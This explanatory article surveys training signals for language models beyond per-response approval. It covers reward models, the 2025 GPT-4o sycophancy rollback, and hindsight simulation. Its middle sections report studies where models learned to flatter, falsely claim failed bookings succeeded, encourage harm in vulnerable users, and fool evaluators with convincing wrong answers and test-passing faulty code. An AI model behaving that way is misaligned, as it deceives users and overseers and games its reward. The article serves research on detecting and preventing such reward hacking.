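# Alternatives to per-response human approval as the training signal for language models

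## How is a language model trained on approval of single responses?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, estimating each time which piece is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, but this alone does not make it an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, continues with George W. Bush, the governor of Florida, John McCain and eventually the Gregorian calendar, as a disorganized web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

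Further training of this sort needs a signal that marks some responses as better than others. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known signal has been *per-response approval*: someone reads a response and rates it or compares it with another on the spot, and the developer trains the model on that judgement. The *rater* who supplies the judgement may be a paid annotator, a user of the product, or a second language model used in place of a person (an *AI judge*). The method for training a model on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Researchers have proposed a range of other signals, many of which keep RLHF's training method but change what raters judge, when they judge it, or what information they have when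 judging.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a shopper asks a chat model to confirm that 20% off followed by another 20% off makes 40% off, so that a $500 washing machine will cost her $300. She is wrong, because the second discount applies to the reduced price of $400, and she will pay $320.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human feedback. The model first learned to imitate good answers to some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then compared different responses to the same prompt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its response can change from one try to the next. One try at the shopper's question might produce a cheerful confirmation of $300, and another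 a correction to $320. A rater reads both and chooses the better one. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for every prompt.

A few tens of thousands of human choices are far too few to steer a model through training directly, so developers use them to fit a *reward model*. This is usually another copy of the language model, altered at its last layer so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

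P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If the two scores are equal, the chance that raters choose A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

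Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. If that probability was 73%, the penalty is 0.31, whereas the opposite choice, with a probability of 27%, would give a penalty of 1.31 and change the scores more.

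The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer need not be correct, since every candidate may be wrong. If both responses to the shopper confirm $300 and the rater prefers the warm one to the curt one, that preference is added to the data like any other.

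The data are also noisy. Any two of the InstructGPT contractors who had supplied training data agreed about 73% of the time. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted their raters' choices about 72% of the time, or 70% for raters whose choices weren't used to fit the models. When raters disagree about two responses, the formula produces a small gap between the scores. It doesn't record why they disagreed, which may be because of carelessness, a near tie, or a minority that wants something else.

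### From a score to a changed model

With the reward model in place, the raters' work is over for that round. The *policy*, which is the language model under training, seen as a rule for choosing responses, receives fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, none of them with human labels), writes a response to each and gets its score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity to maximise is

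average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become since the start. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

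The problem has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Training reweights what the starting model could already produce, and a response with no chance at the outset still has none at the end. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula is a good guide to how strongly a preference acts. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the shopper's question has just two possible responses, that the starting model confirms her sum 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores the confirmation 1 point above the correction. With β at 1, the share of confirmations rises to 40%. With β at 0.5 it rises to 65%, and with β at 0.1 to 99.98%. A gap of 1 stood for a 73 to 27 split among raters. Under a weak penalty, that split produces a model that gives the favoured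 response practically every time.

Two algorithms for approximating the solution recur in the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of the policy's own output and improving the policy on it in several small updates, with a clipping rule that removes the gain from changing any probability too much at once. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has risen, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They can then fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, which are still the training signal.

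Thumbs-up data are users' clicks of approval or disapproval on single responses, with no second response for comparison. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes adding a reward based on these clicks to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

### Why each turn counts as a separate choice

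Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, a term that comes from slot machines, where each pull gives one payout. The policy sees a prompt, writes a response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the program must act next. For example, a robot that turns left must then respond to what is there. In standard RLHF, the policy's response doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset.

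Training on conversations also rewards one response at a time. According to Lambert, raters usually judge only the response to the last message. If they judge every turn, the conversation continues from the response they chose, and developers can later split it into separate prompts, each containing everything up to that point. The policy therefore sees the earlier turns, but what happens later doesn't change the reward for an earlier response. If the shopper answers the false confirmation with "then I have $200 left for a dryer", and the conversation goes wrong from there, the reward for the confirmation stays the same. This makes training simpler, since no live user has to reply and nobody has to work out which of twenty responses caused the twenty-first to go wrong.

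### The four choices behind a training signal

For any training signal, developers have to choose when the rater judges, how much behaviour the judgement covers, what evidence the rater has, and who the rater is. Standard RLHF is one combination of these choices, and developers can change each one without changing the others.

The shopper has every reason to be pleased with the confirmation if she rates it as soon as she has read it, but not if she rates it after standing at the till with $300 in her hand. *Delayed feedback* is a judgement that the rater gives some time after the response, when more of its effects are known. A rater who judges at once has to guess at those effects. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

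In *trajectory-level feedback*, the rater gives a single verdict on a whole conversation or task instead of on one response. If the shopper's conversation continues until she has a plan to spend $500 on a washing machine and $200 on a dryer, a rater who reads all of it has a chance to notice that the plan is $20 short. However, the verdict does not show which response was at fault, and finding that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. Early RLHF was closer to trajectory-level feedback than its later form suggests. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds from video games and simulated robots. They found that a clip took hardly longer to judge than a single moment, and that the program learned considerably more from it.

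Feedback can also be *intermittent*, meaning that raters judge only some of the responses, so the false confirmation may go unrated. In one sense this is true of all RLHF. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, but the reward model predicted their approval for the rest, so every action still received a score. Learning from occasional ratings without such predictions is a separate problem.

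The rater's evidence matters even if the timing stays the same. A rater who has only the two responses must either do the sum or judge by tone, while one with a calculator can find that 500 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 320. A *verification step* checks correctness separately from whether the rater likes the response or agrees with it, so the confirmation of $300 fails even if the shopper enjoyed reading it. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct and whether users like them as distinct considerations in setting its rewards, which leaves open how much each should weigh. Later ratings can often draw on more evidence, because a till receipt exists only after the purchase. But if the shopper gives her rating a week later and has not yet been to the shop, she knows no more than she did on the day.

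The ratings also depend on who gives them. The shopper knows what she wanted from the exchange, but she would also like $300 to be the right answer. A contractor has no stake in the washing machine but must infer what the shopper wanted from a few lines of text. An AI judge can score thousands of such exchanges, but any blind spots it has will affect the scores. InstructGPT's raters were not its users, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may understand a request differently. They describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Lambert lists as unresolved a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The risk is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising users who need correcting. But separating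 the two roles makes a conversation hard to run, because it has to continue in real time and the person typing isn't allowed to choose between the replies.

### Why approval became the usual signal

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, which have a built-in score. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that have no score. For example, nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensors, though most people can recognise one. They trained their systems on comparisons made by contractors who had no special expertise, read a task description of one or two sentences, and took three to five seconds per comparison on average. About an hour of such judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers had no obvious formula for scoring.

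Most requests to a chat model are hard to score automatically. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, where automatic comparison with a known answer is feasible. Human approval can be collected for all of these requests with one procedure, and telling a better response from a worse one is easier than writing a good one.

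This training worked, at least by the standards of 2022. Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Because InstructGPT was trained to produce answers raters prefer, this result alone could not show that its answers were better in any other respect. There was some independent evidence that they were. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Approval and accuracy can therefore rise together, though they may diverge in cases like the shopper's question.

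A single comparison is cheap, but Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, so many teams use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead. Approval is also no longer the only training signal. By September 2026, Lambert was describing RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test or a known answer. In his account, RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to measure.

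## What goes wrong when each response is rewarded for being liked?

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night, the company tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. By Monday it had begun restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

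The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of several changes in the update. OpenAI had also changed the model's use of memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI writes that each "may have played a part", and that it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks sometimes favour the more agreeable response, so OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not mention a training run without the clicks, so its account does not show how much of the shift they caused. The clicks still had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something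 went wrong, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly gone well. The model did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval can be expected to do well on such measures, so the A/B test offered little protection against sycophancy, and none of the other tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it. A few expert testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the A/B results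 look good.

### Three reasons why a rating can mislead

If the shopper with the two 20% discounts gives a thumbs-up to the reply that confirms her sum, it may be because she could not see the outcome. In that case, a rating collected after the purchase would be better.

She may instead have been *unable to check the answer*. In that case, a calculator or a rater with more time or skill could work out the right price the same day, without waiting for the purchase.

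Or she may like being agreed with. She may have half-noticed the mistake and approved the response anyway, in which case a receipt or a calculator might not change what she rewards. To get a better signal, the developer has to ask her a different question, ask somebody else, or weigh her answer against a separate judgement of correctness.

OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these three explanations, and click logs can't, because a click looks the same in each case. Experiments can distinguish between them better because the researchers know what the rater saw and whether the response was right.

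### Training on simulated users

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what might happen if a developer kept training a chat model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to simulate the users, because running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and, in some settings, unethical. The model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In most settings, the same model also simulated the users' ratings.

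Because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't compare two responses, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a set of liked responses and a set of disliked ones. Like DPO, KTO measures how much more likely a response has become since the starting model. It raises that quantity for liked responses and lowers it for disliked ones, and the adjustment weakens once a response is far from a reference level. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky because its formula draws on their theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

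Williams and colleagues ran KTO in a loop. In each round, the policy held thousands of conversations of one or two turns, and simulated users rated its messages. Responses from the conversations with the highest total ratings were used as liked examples for training, and those from the conversations with the lowest totals as disliked examples. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the loop repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Because the users rated new output in every round, a phrasing that got slightly better ratings in one round could become the norm in the next and then grow more extreme.

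In one of the four kinds of setting the researchers built, a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The policy calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. After training, the policy told users that the booking had succeeded, continued as if it had never called the tool, or raised doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. Collecting the rating later could work as a remedy, because the user will probably discover the false claim when no ticket arrives, but showing her the error message would expose it immediately.

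In the advice setting, a simulated user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, gambling or neglecting medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise the ratings of the policy's later messages. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. It still shows a difficulty with waiting for outcomes, because these raters had seen only the pleasant first part of the outcome.

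In the other two settings, users wanted agreement. Therapy users wanted to drink, steal or hurt someone, and they rewarded the policy for supporting that wish. Users with political questions revealed their opinions. The policy often agreed with them even before training, and after training it also agreed strongly with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because the starting model had almost always behaved well outside the advice setting, and KTO could find better-rated behaviour only through random variation in the model's responses. They found similar increases with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

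#### A small minority of users is enough

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users in which only some rewarded bad advice. Each user had a short profile that the policy could read. Users whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others, who seemed independent, rated it badly. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on users being described as gullible.

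Harm this narrow is hard to detect by averaging over users. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the starting model. Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on raters on average.

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This worked somewhat better, but no version of the filter was best in every setting.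 In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned openly harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

These experiments show what the training does if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users rated. Williams and colleagues argue that a small vulnerable minority is plausible, and suggest why feedback might be exploitable: people like validation, they judge before later effects appear, and they don't see everything the chatbot does. They add that some users may deliberately reward bad behaviour to corrupt the model, which giving raters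 more time or evidence wouldn't prevent.

### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied real people on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

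They trained small models with PPO on signals meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare responses from two models. The other was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, the researchers first watched people check programs and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing a problem's two easiest tests.

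They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. The readers had three minutes with the passage, which at around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) would take most people far longer to read. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

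Training barely improved the answers, but the evaluators approved of more of them and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model from similar tasks | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
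| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier mix of questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators were choosing between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the increase either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540).

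Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. The evaluators accepted wrong answers because they lacked the time or the means to check them. A liking for agreement is an unlikely explanation, since they had a financial reason to find the right answer and no opinion of their own to defend.

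Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. So the imperfect reward seems to have caused the misleading answers, though why it was so imperfect is disputed.

#### A later test of the reading result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen and colleagues' code had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage. Since neither the policy nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, training could reward little except how convincing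 an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the policy reason in writing before it answered. Training against the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found no sign of *reward hacking* in the new runs, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

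Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs makes this doubtful. When they kept the new model and removed the text again, accuracy fell back to about chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why accuracy failed to improve, but the change of model or the written reasoning may have helped eliminate the reward hacking. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

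Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that widely used training software commonly cuts texts short, and that developers without the computing power of the largest laboratories may have no alternative. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model trained on similar tasks to imitate people who have too little time to consult a long source. That is reasonable to study, but their original paper presents the set-up as ordinary RLHF and doesn't mention these restrictions.

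The reading result is therefore evidence about what happens when whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer, but poor evidence about what RLHF does by default. The repaired experiment suggests that restoring the evidence needed to check the answer can make approval a useful signal. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Carroll had helped lead the experiments with simulated users.

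A model can also mislead without giving a wrong answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% on the baseline. The model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and *paltering*. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, so a check that only looked for false statements would miss it.

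### How much do raters like being agreed with?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported early evidence that raters favour agreement. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its source in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. The crowdworkers tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. When the researchers optimized the output of Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a model of such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased. For several years, the standard explanation was that models learn to agree because people reward agreement.

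*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the preference is weaker and less uniform than that explanation implies. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they had an AI grader judge whether each claim a user made was valid, and then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

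In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Many pairs were tied on agreeableness. Without these, the more agreeable response was preferred about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

Some of this preference for agreement is deserved. When users made valid factual claims, agreement was more than 14 points higher in the preferred response in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preferred response was also less likely to challenge a user who was right. When the grader looked specifically for unwarranted agreement, it was higher in the preferred response by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

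These averages hide large differences. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The way each dataset was collected may be part of the reason. Chatbot Arena voters are usually judging replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment's annotators compare responses in a study of diverse values. But the datasets also contain different conversations, which may explain some of the difference. Even in Chatbot Arena, people who made invalid claims but signalled that they were open to criticism preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points.

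The grader's judgments are also uncertain. They matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of a test set, but when Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders, any two of the three gave the same verdict on whether a response was inappropriately agreeable only 71 to 78% of the time. With each of the three graders, the researchers still found a small preference for the more agreeable response in every dataset.

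A small preference in the data can have a large effect on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined these comparisons but did not train a model on them. RLHF with a weak penalty can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this process. The datasets also contain comparisons, not thumbs-up clicks like those OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training. The preference for agreement may be stronger in personal conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

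### An AI judge can learn the same preference from its instructions

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how it could return through the *rubric*, the written list of criteria the judge uses to score a response. From a catalogue of values that other researchers had observed in conversations with AI systems, they selected 20 that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness nevertheless rewarded responses that validated the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

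For every value there was also an opposite rubric that played the value down. The researchers used each of the 40 rubrics to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. The judge scores them, and training reinforces each response according to

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

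Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, can make even small differences between responses affect training considerably.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested the models on messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Models trained with rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily, from 0.34 after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and the experiment ended before it was clear where the growth would stop. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, with the largest gap, 5.98 points, for supportiveness.

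A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points to a rate that was already high. Of twenty values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it used one small model and values selected to produce the effect, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

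Some sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, without further training, by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before each test message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, which lends some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The researchers don't attribute these differences to how each developer trained its model, but the lowest rates show that a model can avoid inappropriate agreement in almost all of its replies to these messages.

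## Does feedback improve when it is given after the outcome is known?

Someone who rates a response immediately is partly rating a forecast of how things will turn out. If the shopper with the two discounts approves of the reply that confirms her $300, she does so believing that $300 will be enough. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the response itself can create such beliefs. A policy can therefore earn better ratings by raising the rater's expectations, whether or not they are met. They propose *hindsight feedback*, in which the rater judges a response only after seeing a real or simulated outcome, and call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

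### How hindsight simulation works

Liang and colleagues simulate the results of acting on a model's advice. Letting real users act on a half-trained model's advice and asking them later how it went would be slow, and bad advice would harm some of them. In the simulation, a user, who may be a person or a language model playing one, talks with the model being trained and makes a decision based on its advice. A *world model* then predicts the result of that decision. The rater sees this result before judging the conversation, and the developer trains the model on these judgements with PPO or DPO as usual.

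The shopper decides to set out with $300. The world model simulates the checkout, where the washing machine costs $320, and she rates the confirmation knowing that she came home without one.

With *partial hindsight*, the rater learns roughly what a real customer would, such as whether the product she bought does what she wanted. With *oracle hindsight*, she has all the information about the outcome.

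### Why a simulated outcome can remove the reward for false hopes

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards she receives at each step after the conversation. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead has γ^t times the weight of one received now. Let EU(s, z) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and the conversation has left her in state of mind z. Her state of mind matters because it determines what she does next. Then

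foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the user believes in after the conversation,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the world model predicts.

Immediate feedback follows the foresight value, which depends on what the user believes will happen. RLHS trains on the hindsight value instead, which depends on the outcome. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Under the world model, the set on offer has a 20% chance of being 8K. If the policy reports those odds, she can expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying, so she doesn't buy, and both values are 0. If the policy convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys. Her foresight value rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value falls to −0.6. Training on immediate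 feedback therefore favours the false assurance over the honest answer, while training on hindsight does the opposite.

This works only if the world model's prediction doesn't depend on the policy's claims. If the world model's prompt includes the conversation, a confident claim about 8K might lead it to simulate a sharp picture, and the policy would again be rewarded for exaggerating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of that prompt. The response still affects the reward through the customer's decision, as it should.

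The world model's estimates can be wrong even though the policy cannot influence them. If the world model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and training would teach the policy to encourage a bad purchase. But the policy's wording could not raise that estimate, so training would not reward it for exaggerating the odds. Immediate feedback, by contrast, creates a constant incentive to mislead the rater.

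### How far ahead does the rater have to see?

A simulation has to stop somewhere. If it stops after N steps, Liang and colleagues show that the measured difference in utility between any two policies differs from the true difference by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a single step. This is the largest difference that all the steps after N could make. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The most utility anyone could collect under these assumptions is 10, so at N = 0 nearly everything that matters may still lie ahead.

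The same limit applies to a rater's choices. Suppose one outcome is truly better by 1 point, and the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula. She would choose the better outcome 73% of the time if she saw the whole future, between 72% and 74% of the time if she saw 50 steps, and between 48% and 89% of the time if she saw 20.

These figures depend heavily on γ. With γ at 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, the limit after 50 steps is still about 60 out of a possible 100. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation ends, and it assumes that the steps the rater saw were right. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users gave their ratings after seeing only the pleasant beginning, which is an example of stopping too early.

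### What happened in the simulated shops

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop that offered three versions of a product, such as a television or a laptop. Each version had a price and eight features, each of which could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot had the full product details, but the customer had to ask for them. The researchers built a restaurant guide and a course adviser in the same way.

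Meta's Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model. It chatted with two shops' chatbots and picked the one that gave more satisfactory service. This produced 10,000 comparisons in each setting for training two smaller Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Because the researchers had written the product details, they could also compute how well each customer had really done. Their *true utility* score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needs. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Two sets had 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77. The policy trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set whose resolution the product details did not specify. The policy trained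 with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

For Llama 2 7B trained with PPO, the averages were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama 3.1 70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, Llama 2 7B as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Training with DPO did less harm, though true utility was still −0.51. Partial hindsight made true utility positive under both algorithms, but 0.18 is a modest score. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility.

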